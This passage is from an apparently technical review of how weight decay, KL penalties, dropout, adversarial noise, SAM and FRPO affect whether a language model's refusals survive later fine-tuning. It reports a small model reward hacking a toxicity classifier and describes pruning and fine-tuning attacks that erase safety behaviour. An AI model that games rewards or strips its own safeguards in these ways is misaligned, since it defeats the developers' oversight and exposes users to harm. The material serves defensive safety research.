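For the safety task, Han and colleagues mixed 20,000 Alpaca instructions with 300, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safety examples and fine-tuned the pretrained models on each mixture. They then gave every model 100 harmful prompts. A separate model scored each answer for harmfulness from 0 to 4.

The paper lists safety among the tasks on which models with a λ above 0.1 performed better. So a higher λ in pretraining seems to help a model learn safe behaviour from a given set of examples. The paper presents the scores only in charts and does not state the size of the improvement.

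The result calls for some caution because the test used only a hundred prompts, although a trend that recurs across five groups of models is more convincing than any single comparison. The harmfulness score also differs from ASR, because a weak model that tries to help and fails may score as fairly harmless. The test included no harmless prompts, so it could not measure over-refusal.

### Does a more plastic model lose safety faster?

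The plasticity that helps a model learn safety behaviour more readily could also help later training undo it. Han and colleagues did not fine-tune their safety-trained models again, so their experiment cannot show whether this happens.

An appendix to the paper examines the trade-off between plasticity and stability for general abilities. It compares each model's accuracy on five common-sense and language benchmarks before and after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, and counts a smaller change as greater stability. The more plastic models tended to have higher benchmark accuracy after fine-tuning, but in some cases they were less stable.

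A model can lose more safety during fine-tuning and still end up safer if it was safer to begin with. A company that releases a model for others to fine-tune wants the final attack success rate to be low, however much it rose. But the size of the rise matters more when customers train the model several times, since a faster loss of safety could eventually cancel out any initial advantage.

The appendix also reports accuracy before fine-tuning, and λ made little difference to it in most groups. Han and colleagues conclude that weight decay does not seem to affect this accuracy. That holds for the λ values that were best after fine-tuning, but not for every value they tried. In the OLMo-2 models with the longest training, accuracy fell from 0.61 at λ = 0.1 to 0.56 at λ = 1, so too much decay can apparently reduce a model's general ability even before fine-tuning.

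Stronger weight decay could plausibly make refusals either less or more durable. Ji and colleagues found that models with more safety training lost it faster when trained on unsafe data, which suggests that easily acquired safety could be easily lost. But if stronger decay gives a model better-organized internal representations, later training might change other behaviours without disturbing refusals.

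A study of very small networks gives the second argument some support. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer models to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, then fine-tuned them to refuse one of these tasks. The internal circuits for the two tasks were more separate in models that had mostly practised one task early in pretraining, and these models were less likely to refuse the wrong task. This pattern broadly held when the researchers varied weight decay, which they did only as a robustness check. They measured excessive refusal but did not test whether the refusals survived further training on something else.

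No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied λ by itself and then measured how well refusals survive later fine-tuning. Several come close:

- *Beyond Average Safety* measures safety after later fine-tuning but keeps λ at 0.1 for every method.
- *TamperBench* (2026), a test of how well safety training withstands tampering, searches λ between 0 and 0.3 together with other settings, so the effect of λ alone is hard to separate.
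- *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses no weight decay in its main Qwen runs and λ = 0.01 in some additional ones, but the learning rate and batch size differ between them too.

Research on other pretraining settings suggests that developers may not always have to trade stability for plasticity. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a higher peak learning rate in pretraining let models learn code while forgetting less of what they knew, even where it made the pretraining loss worse. The proposed reason is that high learning rates lead to flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that models become sharper as the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, and then forget more in fine-tuning. Neither study measured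 refusals or varied λ.

A direct test would take fairly little additional compute, because models that differ only in λ have already been pretrained once at the scale of a billion weights. Researchers could give each model the same safety training, fine-tune it on ordinary data such as Dolly, and measure ASR before and after fine-tuning. They would need to run the comparison in two ways. Giving every model the same number of safety examples would show which λ produces the safest model after fine-tuning. Training every model to the same ASR before fine-tuning would show whether a more plastic model loses its refusals faster or only starts with more of them.

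## Setting the KL penalty in reinforcement learning

A KL penalty limits how far a model's answers move from those of a reference model, whereas weight decay acts on the model's weights. The penalty's strength, β, sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given amount of movement. Whether the penalty protects refusals depends on β, what the reward favours and which model serves as the reference.

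### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, p_ref(y) the reference model's probability for that answer, and r(y) the reward, which is the answer's score. RL with a KL penalty maximizes

J = Σ p(y) r(y) − β KL(p‖p_ref), where KL(p‖p_ref) = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/p_ref(y)]

and the sums run over all possible answers. The first term is the average reward. The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree.

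Since r(y) is the same as β ln e^(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

J = −β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / (p_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β))]

The quantities p_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into probabilities:

p*(y) = p_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes J = −β KL(p‖p*) + β ln Z. Training can't change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when p equals p*. The best model under this objective is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r(y)/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) gives the same derivation.

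### What β does to a refusal

Suppose the reference model refuses to write the bank scam message 98% of the time, and the reward model scores complying 1 point higher than refusing. The odds of complying start at 2 to 98, and training to the optimum multiplies them by e^(1/β). The table shows how often the optimal model complies in this case and three others.

| β | Reference complies 2%, complying earns 1 more | Reference complies 2%, equal rewards | Reference complies 2%, refusing earns 1 more | Reference complies 50%, refusing earns 1 more |
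|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 0.7% | 27% |
| 0.25 | 53% | 2% | 0.04% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 2% | 0.0001% | 0.005% |

When complying earns more, a larger β reduces compliance but never brings it back to 2%, because the penalty weakens the incentive to comply without removing it. At β = 0.25, for example, always complying would earn the full point but incur a penalty of 0.98, making it hardly better than not changing. Complying 53% of the time earns 0.53 with a penalty of only 0.34.

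When both answers receive the same reward, the multiplier cancels out and the model complies 2% of the time at every β. In that case, a weak penalty does no harm, at least at the optimum.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, because only the ratio of reward to β enters the formula. Zhao and colleagues used a β of 0.2 with one reward model, whose scores mostly fell between −5 and 5, and a β of 2 with another, whose scores usually fell between −10 and 10. A reward one point higher multiplies an answer's odds by about 148 in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

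The formula also describes where training would end, and a real run may stop far from that point. GRPO, a common RL method, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. If the model complies 2% of the time, about 90% of groups of five contain only refusals. When those refusals all earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the reward in these groups. A bad incentive can therefore go unnoticed early in a run and change the model's behaviour later, once the model complies often enough that many groups contain both refusals and compliant answers.

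### Which model to use as the reference

The reference is usually the model after SFT, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning. If the reference often complies with harmful requests, the KL penalty can limit how much safety training reduces that compliance. In the last column of the table, the trained model still complies with 27% of harmful requests at β = 1, even though the reward favours refusing.

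The KL penalty measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, which need not be the model at the start of the run. A developer could begin mathematics training from a safety-trained model but keep an older checkpoint as the reference, perhaps because the training script still loads it. The penalty would then pull the model towards the older checkpoint's weaker refusals, and a larger β would strengthen that pull.

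*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however high its reward. Language models give almost every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so in practice no reference model completely rules out a harmful answer.

### How a penalty preserves rare harmful answers

This matters most for failures that are already rare. Zhao and colleagues note that a model may answer billions of queries, so even a one-in-a-million failure is a large risk. By the formula, cutting a 2% failure rate to one in a million requires the reward for refusing to be about 9.9 × β points higher than the reward for complying. That gap is about 1 point at β = 0.1 but nearly 10 at β = 1, which is more than many scoring rules can give.

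Zhao and colleagues conclude more generally that if the reference model sometimes produces bad answers, the optimal model under any KL penalty does too. Any model that produces fewer bad answers than this optimal model must score worse on the objective, which counts both reward and penalty. Near the end of training, a developer who wants fewer rare failures therefore has to accept a lower score.

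The penalty is only part of the problem. Standard RL directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces it, which happens less often as training succeeds. Zhao and colleagues showed this with DistilGPT2, a very small model, which they trained to complete "This man is a" with up to two inoffensive tokens. The completions were short enough to calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Without a penalty, standard RL cut that probability quickly and then made little further progress. Adding a penalty with a β of 0.1 or 1 gave essentially the same results.

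RePULSe trains a second model to find low-scoring answers, then lowers the probability of those answers in the main model. It gave a better trade-off between average score and the frequency of bad answers in instruction-tuned models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, both trained with a KL penalty. An answer counted as bad if its reward-model score fell below a chosen threshold. The experiments did not include later fine-tuning, so they can't show whether the improvement lasts.

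### References that move

A fixed reference limits how far a model can move away from it in total. Some developers find this too restrictive and update the reference during training.

One way to loosen the KL penalty during training is to replace the reference model with the current model at intervals. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that these resets worked better than either a fixed β or one that fell during training. The paper notes that if every round of training reaches its optimum, the result after i rounds is the same as using the original reference with a penalty of β/i. In the scam example with β = 1, the model would comply 5% of the time after one round, 13% after two, 53% after four and 99.8% after ten. A developer who reported only "β = 1", and not the number of rounds, would make the limit sound much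 stronger than it is.

The reference can also be the model that generated the latest batch of answers. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this version of the penalty with a β of 0.04 for models trained from scratch, and finds that GRPO collapses without it when rewards are sparse. This penalty limits how quickly the model changes but not how far it ends up from the original model, so refusals could gradually disappear even while training remains stable.

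A third approach keeps the reference model frozen but uses it to edit the main model's answers. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) had the reference model correct each answer with as few changes as possible, and trained the main model towards the corrected version. They compared this with a fixed KL penalty and with no constraint, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on general questions and on programming. Reward levelled off early with the fixed penalty, and rose and then collapsed with no constraint. With the edited answers, it kept rising, even as the model moved steadily further from the reference.

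The training experiments measure reward and movement but not refusals. The method discards any correction that doesn't earn a higher reward than the original answer, which could be a problem for safety. If the reward favours complying, the method would discard a correction that replaced a scam message with a refusal.

### Staying close without a penalty

Two studies compared how much a model forgets in RL and in SFT, and both included RL at β = 0. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They used GRPO with no KL penalty and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and separately trained with SFT on the same prompts. They ran dozens of settings of each method to compare models that had learned the new task equally well.

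Scores on earlier abilities stayed nearly unchanged as the new skill improved with RL, but fell with SFT, most sharply in mathematics. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task's prompts. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification network and 71% in the language models. In the small network, measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for at most 58%.

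Shenfeld and colleagues argue that the difference arises because RL trains a model on its own answers, while SFT can pull it towards answers it would rarely have written. Two further experiments support this. A version of RL that learned only from correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO, and SFT on answers written by an RL-trained model matched RL's results.

Under idealized conditions, RL without a penalty provably ends at the model closest to the starting one among all those that always succeed. The optimum with a KL penalty approaches the same model as β shrinks towards zero. Correct answers keep their relative proportions, and the probability of all other answers falls to zero. This is reassuring for mathematics, but if only complying earns a reward, the closest model that always succeeds always complies.

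None of their tests measured refusals. The nearest was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) did include safety tests in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They measured the gain on that task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points. The table gives the two larger models' results for SFT on answers from a 70-billion-weight Llama and for GRPO with a β of 0.05.

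| Model | Trained on | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | RL gain | RL drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
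| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues then repeated the RL runs with β = 0. The balance between gain and drop stayed similar except in Llama models trained on IFEval. They conclude that RL forgets little because it trains on the model's own answers, and that the KL penalty is not the main reason.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing β = 0 on safety, but the result is hard to interpret because the paper reports only the average drop across five tests, two of which (WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest) concern safety. The 3.4-point average drop for Llama on IFEval could reflect a small loss on all five tests, or a loss of 8.5 points on both safety tests and none on the rest.

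Chen and colleagues also doubt that KL divergence predicts forgetting as well as *RL's Razor* suggests. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation was only 0.52. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, SFT on MMLU produced a divergence of 48 and a drop of 29 points, while RL on Countdown produced a larger divergence of 71 and no drop. The results may differ partly because Chen and colleagues pooled several tasks, which can weaken a relationship that holds within one. Either way, a low KL divergence on mathematics prompts is weak evidence that a model still refuses to help a scammer.

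RL's tendency to stay close to the starting model has limits. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to move through a scene to a target viewpoint, first with SFT and then with GRPO. Success fell from 24.8% after SFT to 9.4% after GRPO with a β of 0.01, and only to 15.0% with a stronger KL penalty (β of 0.05).

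### The theorem on safety drift

Cho and colleagues analyse RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. They divide the possible answers to a prompt into types. Each type has a fixed chance of earning the reward, g, and a fixed chance of being safe, s. At the optimum, training multiplies the probability of each type by w = e^(g/β) and rescales. The change in average safety is then at most

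|Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

where the covariance and the average both use the reference model's probabilities. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and average safety doesn't change, whatever the value of β. In the scam example at β = 0.25, they are completely dependent, and the formula gives a drop of 51 points, from 98% refusals to 47%.

Without independence, Cho and colleagues give a worst-case limit on the change in safety equal to the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of how far the optimum is from the reference. This limit is often too loose to be useful. Suppose β is very small and each type of answer is either always right or always wrong. If the reference model is right 80% of the time, the limit allows safety to change by up to 50 percentage points. If the reference model is right half the time or less, the limit allows any change.

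The theorem also leaves out how training on one kind of prompt affects another. A run on school mathematics never computes a reward or a penalty for a request to write a scam message. Cho and colleagues suggest that a reward of zero outside the target task gives independence, which holds in the formula but not necessarily in a model whose weights are shared across prompts. An update made for mathematics could change a refusal, and the penalty would not measure that change. Computing the penalty on harmful requests too would close part of this gap.

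Their experiments covered six RL-trained models and two SFT-trained ones, all based on Qwen2.5, with 1,418 harmful prompts in five sets. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 points after RL and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. The average conceals a difference between the starting models, which is clear in the largest set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails:

| Starting model | Later training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
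|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, OpenThinker | 9.9% | 27.5% |
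| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, s1.1 | 9.9% | 50.3% |

All the improvement on this set came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered most harmful requests before RL. The three RL runs that started from instruction-tuned models, which had more safety behaviour to lose, all ended slightly or moderately worse. The largest model's rise from 9.9% to 15.7% is too large for the choice of prompts to explain, though the same model barely changed on the four smaller sets. RL did far less damage than SFT, but it did not fully preserve safety in the instruction-tuned models, which matter most to a developer.

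The KL penalty probably contributed little to the result. Cho and colleagues appear to have used a β of 0.0001 for the 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model. With a reward of 0 or 1, even the larger value multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^1000 at the optimum, so the penalty hardly restrains the model. Training on the model's own answers and stopping early are more likely explanations. The paper doesn't include a run at β = 0, which would have helped separate the penalty's effect from theirs.

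### When reward and safety are linked

Reward is plausibly independent of safety in school mathematics, where answers are neither safe nor unsafe, but this is less plausible for other kinds of task. A model may earn a point for correctly answering a chemistry question about a toxic compound and nothing for refusing. A programming task may ask for code that breaks into a server, with automatic tests that pass if the code works. In both cases, as in the scam example, the reward favours complying.

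The damage depends on how strongly safety and reward are linked. For example, 90% of the reference model's answers to a coding prompt might be safe, with 50% of the safe answers and 60% of the unsafe ones passing the tests. Even with almost no penalty, the share of safe answers at the optimum then falls only to 88%. But if every safe answer is a refusal and refusals always score zero, the same training eliminates safe answers. A few prompts like that could matter more than the choice between two small values of β.

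The KL penalty can also affect safety behaviour less predictably, through reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what the developer wanted. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with DistilGPT2, the model trained without a penalty ended up writing "This man is a member member" because the toxicity classifier gave it a good score. With a very strong penalty (β = 10), the model wrote phrases such as "college professor". The hack was harmless, but a reward model that scores confident detail as helpfulness could reward detailed instructions for fraud in the same way.

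A KL penalty limits such damage by keeping the model near answers it would already have given. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" and argues that improving the reward is more direct. That fits the worked example, where raising β from 0.1 to 1 reduces compliance from 99.8% to 5%, but making the two rewards equal reduces it to 2% at any β. These studies of reward hacking don't measure refusals, so it is unclear how often hacking weakens refusals in practice.

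### The case for β = 0

In RL from human feedback, a learned model of people's preferences supplies the reward. Lambert says most implementations regularize this training with a KL penalty to a reference model. Lambert adds in *Lecture 10* that best practices are different for RL with verifiable rewards.

Setting β = 0 is an established choice for reasoning, though it is hard to say what share of developers do it. *RL's Razor* used it throughout. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* cites two large 2025 projects (Hu et al. and Yu et al.) that trained reasoning models without the penalty. Others keep a small penalty, such as the 0.001 that *Target Policy Optimization* uses for language models on GSM8K.

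The main argument for removing the KL penalty (β = 0) is that it discourages new ways of solving problems. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to decide whether a question needs long reasoning or a quick answer. The starting model rarely answers quickly or stops reasoning early, so penalising departures from it would discourage the behaviour being trained. The paper also describes the penalty as unnecessary, and possibly harmful, in long reasoning runs. Without the penalty, the developer also doesn't have to run a second model during training.

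Removing the KL penalty can produce only a small measured gain in accuracy. *AGPO* (2026) compared three values of β on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the MATH test, the model solved 77.2% of problems at the first attempt with β = 0, 76.8% with 0.0005 and 76.3% with 0.001. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, the scores were 30.1%, 29.2% and 28.5%. Differences this small could partly reflect chance, although β = 0 scored highest on all five tests. *AGPO* also reports that performance declined noticeably when training at β = 0 continued for hundreds of steps.

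*APO* (2025) found a similar pattern in a model that reasons about images. Without the penalty (β = 0), the model learned faster at first, but its reasoning later got worse, which the paper attributes to forgetting. With the penalty, it improved more slowly but did better on general tests. Setting β = 0 may therefore speed up learning in a short run without much harm to the model's abilities, but the harm may be greater in a long run.

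For refusals, the content of the training prompts probably matters more than these differences in accuracy. If no prompt rewards a harmful answer, the formula gives little reason to expect that β = 0 will do harm, although side effects on other prompts are still possible. If some prompts do reward harmful answers, the penalty is one of the few things that limits compliance with harmful requests, and a gain of about one point in mathematics is a poor reason to remove it.

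## Dropout, noise and safety training built to survive later fine-tuning

A KL penalty protects refusals during later fine-tuning only if the person doing the fine-tuning uses one. Once a developer releases a model's weights, customers choose their own training settings, so the developer's remaining option is to make refusals more durable during the initial safety training. Dropout is the oldest regularizer that might do this, though there is almost no direct evidence that it does. Newer methods are designed for this purpose.

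### Dropout

At each training step, dropout sets each unit's activity to zero with probability p. It divides the activity of the remaining units by 1 − p, which keeps the average the same. At p = 0.1, a unit with an activity of 2 drops to 0 one time in ten and rises to 2.22 otherwise. Dropout picks a new random set of units to zero at each step, and after training it zeroes none.

If a model's refusal to write the bank scam message depends on a single unit, dropout at p = 0.1 disables the refusal in 10% of training passes. Each failure pushes the model towards refusing through other units as well. If any one of three units can produce the refusal, dropout disables it in only 0.1% of passes. Dropout therefore favours spare copies, and later fine-tuning would have to disturb all of them to remove the refusal.

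There is some evidence that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, as Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) suggest in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. They pretrained small models with and without dropout, then tried to change facts that the BERT models among them had learned. One editing method succeeded slightly more often on models trained without dropout, and another showed no significant difference. BERT fills in missing words and doesn't answer requests, so the result is weak evidence about refusals.

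Dropout also made the pretrained models worse at predicting text, at grammar and at answering questions. Most developers had already abandoned it in pretraining, where a model trains on its data about once and has little chance to overfit. Early networks used a rate of 0.5, BERT and GPT-2 used 0.1, and none is reported for recent open models such as LLaMA.

Dropout is still an option in LoRA fine-tuning, where it acts only on the small set of added weights being trained. *ALLoRA* (2024) finds that a high dropout rate gives the worst results after short fine-tuning and the best after long fine-tuning, when overfitting sets in. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) finds that dropout makes it harder for an attacker to work out which examples a model was trained on. Neither result concerns whether a model refuses harmful requests.

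Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether using dropout in safety training or in a later LoRA run helps refusals last. If LoRA dropout did seem to protect refusals in a short run, the first explanation to rule out would be that it had slowed learning. Any spare copies of the refusal signal that dropout creates may also not help much if harmless fine-tuning overrides the signal without erasing it, as Guo and colleagues found.

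### Switching off the units that matter most

Random dropout rarely switches off the units that refusals depend on. Several recent methods find those units and switch them off during safety training, so the model has to learn to refuse without them.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the method closest to ordinary dropout in *No Single Neuron of Failure*. They switched off the 8,000 units that contributed most to refusals and applied dropout at a rate of 0.15 to the rest. They then attacked the finished models by pruning, or deleting, the units that seemed most important for safety. Under the strongest attack, the original Qwen2.5-7B answered 279 of 313 harmful requests, a version with conventional safety training answered 245, and the version trained with their method answered 9. Because the method combines targeted switching-off with dropout, these results don't show what dropout contributed.

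Refusals seem to move to new units as training goes on. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) switched off 5% of units in each layer, choosing them afresh every 200 steps. Their method cut the success rate of a pruning attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 89% to 4%. When they chose the units only once, at the start, the success rate was 29%.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, instead removed directions, which are patterns of activity across many units. In each of ten rounds, they found a direction that produced refusals, removed it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. Removing all ten directions from the finished Llama3-8B raised its ASR from 0% to only 1%. They also trained a variant in which each round removed only the newest direction. That model also learned several refusal directions, but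 its ASR reached 97% when all ten were removed. Having many refusal directions is evidently not enough if the model still needs most of them at once.

These methods can also make models refuse harmless prompts. Coalson and Hong's method lowered Llama2-7B's compliance with harmless XSTest prompts from 72% to 46%, but Llama3-8B's only from 98% to 92%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which randomly removes a refusal direction during training, reports that a removal probability of 0.5 worked best and that higher values made the model refuse too much.

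This shows that training can spread a refusal across a network. It is weaker evidence that the refusal will survive later fine-tuning, which leaves every unit in place and adjusts the weights between them. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually prune safety-critical units during training, but they explicitly exclude adversarial fine-tuning from the attacks they defend against.

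### Adding noise to internal activity

*Vaccine* (2024) was designed to help safety training survive later fine-tuning, and describes itself as the first defence against fine-tuning on harmful data. Its premise is that such fine-tuning shifts the model's internal activations, so safety training should expose the model to similar shifts beforehand.

Each training step takes two passes. The first finds the small change to the model's activations that would most increase the loss on the safety examples. The second adds that change at every layer and updates the weights so that the model still gives the safe answer. This is harsher than dropout because the noise is always chosen to do the most damage.

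*Vaccine* reports significantly less harmful output after fine-tuning on harmful data, with a minor loss of performance. It also acknowledges that the method requires extra computation and extends poorly to RL from human feedback. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) perturbs only selected layers, because storing activations, gradients and noise for all layers takes a lot of memory.

Using more safety data can also help refusals last. In *LoX* (2025), a model safety-trained on 22,500 examples had an attack success rate (ASR) of 33% after fine-tuning on GSM8K, compared with 15% for a model safety-trained on 65,600 examples. A fair test of added noise would therefore hold the amount of safety data constant. The benefit of more safety data may depend on the later fine-tuning, since Ji and colleagues found the opposite pattern when that fine-tuning used unsafe data.

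### Flat solutions in weight space

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) perturbs the weights instead of the activations. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, measures the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This steers training towards a flat solution, where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Calculating a second gradient at each step roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

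*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* explains why flatness should help with an approximation for small changes to a well-trained model:

rise in loss ≈ ½ d²κ

Here d is the distance the weights move in later fine-tuning, and κ is the curvature of the original loss in that direction. A small learning rate reduces d, whereas SAM is meant to reduce κ. If κ falls by three quarters, the weights can move twice as far for the same damage. The developer can't know in advance which direction a customer's fine-tuning will move the weights, so SAM has to reduce curvature in general, and the directions it flattens may not include that one.

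Training a 60-million-parameter model to write code raised its loss on pretraining text by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and 0.1 after pretraining with SAM, although both versions of the model learned the code equally well. SAM also helps when applied late in training. Using it for 50 billion tokens on a 1B model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics. SAM still reduced forgetting when the researchers compared small models with the same pretraining loss, so slower learning doesn't explain the benefit.

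These figures describe general ability. Refusals may be harder to protect this way because Peng and colleagues found that safety drops abruptly at the edge of a basin. A formula based on smooth curvature can't locate that edge.

### The worst reward nearby

A small change in the weights can alter a model's answers a lot or hardly at all. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) therefore look for flatness with respect to changes in the answers rather than the weights. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), trains a model to keep a high safety reward even after the worst change within a set KL distance.

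For a given prompt, let p(y) be the safety-trained model's probability for answer y, q(y) the probability after later fine-tuning, and r(y) the reward. FRPO chooses p to maximize

min Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(p‖p_ref)

where the minimum is over every q with KL(q‖p) ≤ ρ. The budget ρ says how far later fine-tuning may move the model. The second term is the usual KL penalty during safety training.

Nobody can search through every possible q, but the problem has a dual form, an equivalent version that needs no search. For any positive number τ, define

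q*(y) = p(y) e^(−r(y)/τ) / Z, with Z = Σ p(y) e^(−r(y)/τ)

This q* is the safety-trained model tilted towards its own worst answers. It has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, but with the sign of the reward reversed. Rearranging the terms gives

Σ q(y) r(y) + τ KL(q‖p) = τ KL(q‖q*) − τ ln Z

KL(q‖q*) can't be negative and KL(q‖p) is at most ρ, so every model within the budget satisfies

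Σ q(y) r(y) ≥ −τ ln Z − τρ

Maximizing the right-hand side over τ gives the exact worst case. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead fix τ before training. This makes τρ a constant, so FRPO maximizes the average of −τ ln Z over prompts, minus the KL penalty.

### Why variable rewards lose out

Two models can have the same average safety reward of 0.9 but behave differently. One gives slightly imperfect refusals that always score 0.9. The other refuses perfectly 90% of the time, scoring 1, and writes the scam message the other 10%, scoring 0. The table shows −τ ln Z for each.

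| τ | Always scores 0.9 | Scores 1 in 90% of answers and 0 in 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

When τ is very large, FRPO reduces to ordinary RL and scores the two models equally, but when τ is small, it scores the consistent model much higher. The inconsistent model already writes scam messages, so later fine-tuning only has to make them more common.

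For large τ, the objective is approximately the average reward minus its variance divided by 2τ. With the best τ for a given budget, this becomes

average reward − √(2ρ × variance)

and that best τ is the standard deviation of the reward divided by √(2ρ).

In practice, FRPO modifies GRPO without adding computation. It samples eight answers to each prompt and gives extra weight to those that score below the group's average. With rewards of 0 for complying and 1 for refusing, and a τ of 0.2, the formula gives a single compliant answer among seven refusals nearly seven times the push that each compliant answer gets when half the group complies. The ratio is 1.75 in the GRPO version that Sabbaghi and colleagues use for comparison. FRPO therefore concentrates on failures that have become rare, but like GRPO it can learn only from those it samples.

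The method also needs two corrections. The first is a baseline term that steadies the updates, without which the model collapsed into gibberish. The second corrects the bias that comes from estimating ln Z from only eight answers. Omitting this second correction made no visible difference during safety training, but the model became harmful faster in later fine-tuning.

### A budget of KL per token

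To choose τ, a developer has to guess how much customers' fine-tuning will change the model. Sabbaghi and colleagues measured this change as KL divergence per token. At 0.3, the fine-tuned model gives each token it writes a probability that is, on average, about 1.35 times what the model would have given it before fine-tuning. At 0.02, the factor is 1.02.

They fine-tuned Mistral models in 48 settings, varying the dataset (Alpaca or GSM8K), the learning rate (10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴), the number of epochs (one or two), and the method (full fine-tuning or LoRA). Most runs moved the model by 0.02 to 0.3 per token. Beyond 0.3, the helpfulness score collapsed. Earlier runs on GSM8K, which included Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion weights, showed a similar limit, and the larger models lost less safety.

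By the end of safety training, the standard deviation of the reward was about 0.07. Dividing by √(2ρ) gives a τ of 0.35 for a budget ρ of 0.02 and 0.09 for a budget of 0.3. Sabbaghi and colleagues also tried values of τ from 0.05 to 5. A τ of 0.2 worked best for Qwen, and 0.2 and 0.5 worked best for Mistral, so they used 0.2 in the main comparisons. Nearby values did almost as well.

The formula's agreement with experiment is encouraging but somewhat lucky. The derivation measures KL over whole answers, not per token. A 100-token answer at 0.1 per token has a total divergence of about 10, and the formula would then give a τ of only 0.016. The per-token budget may work because the training code averages over tokens. The formula is safer to use as a rule of thumb than as a guarantee.

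The budget could be useful even to a developer who never runs FRPO. Anyone with the weights from before and after a customer's fine-tuning can measure how far the model moved, and a value above 0.3 would be a warning sign. A low value is less reassuring, because KL divergence tracked forgetting only loosely in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

### What survived later fine-tuning

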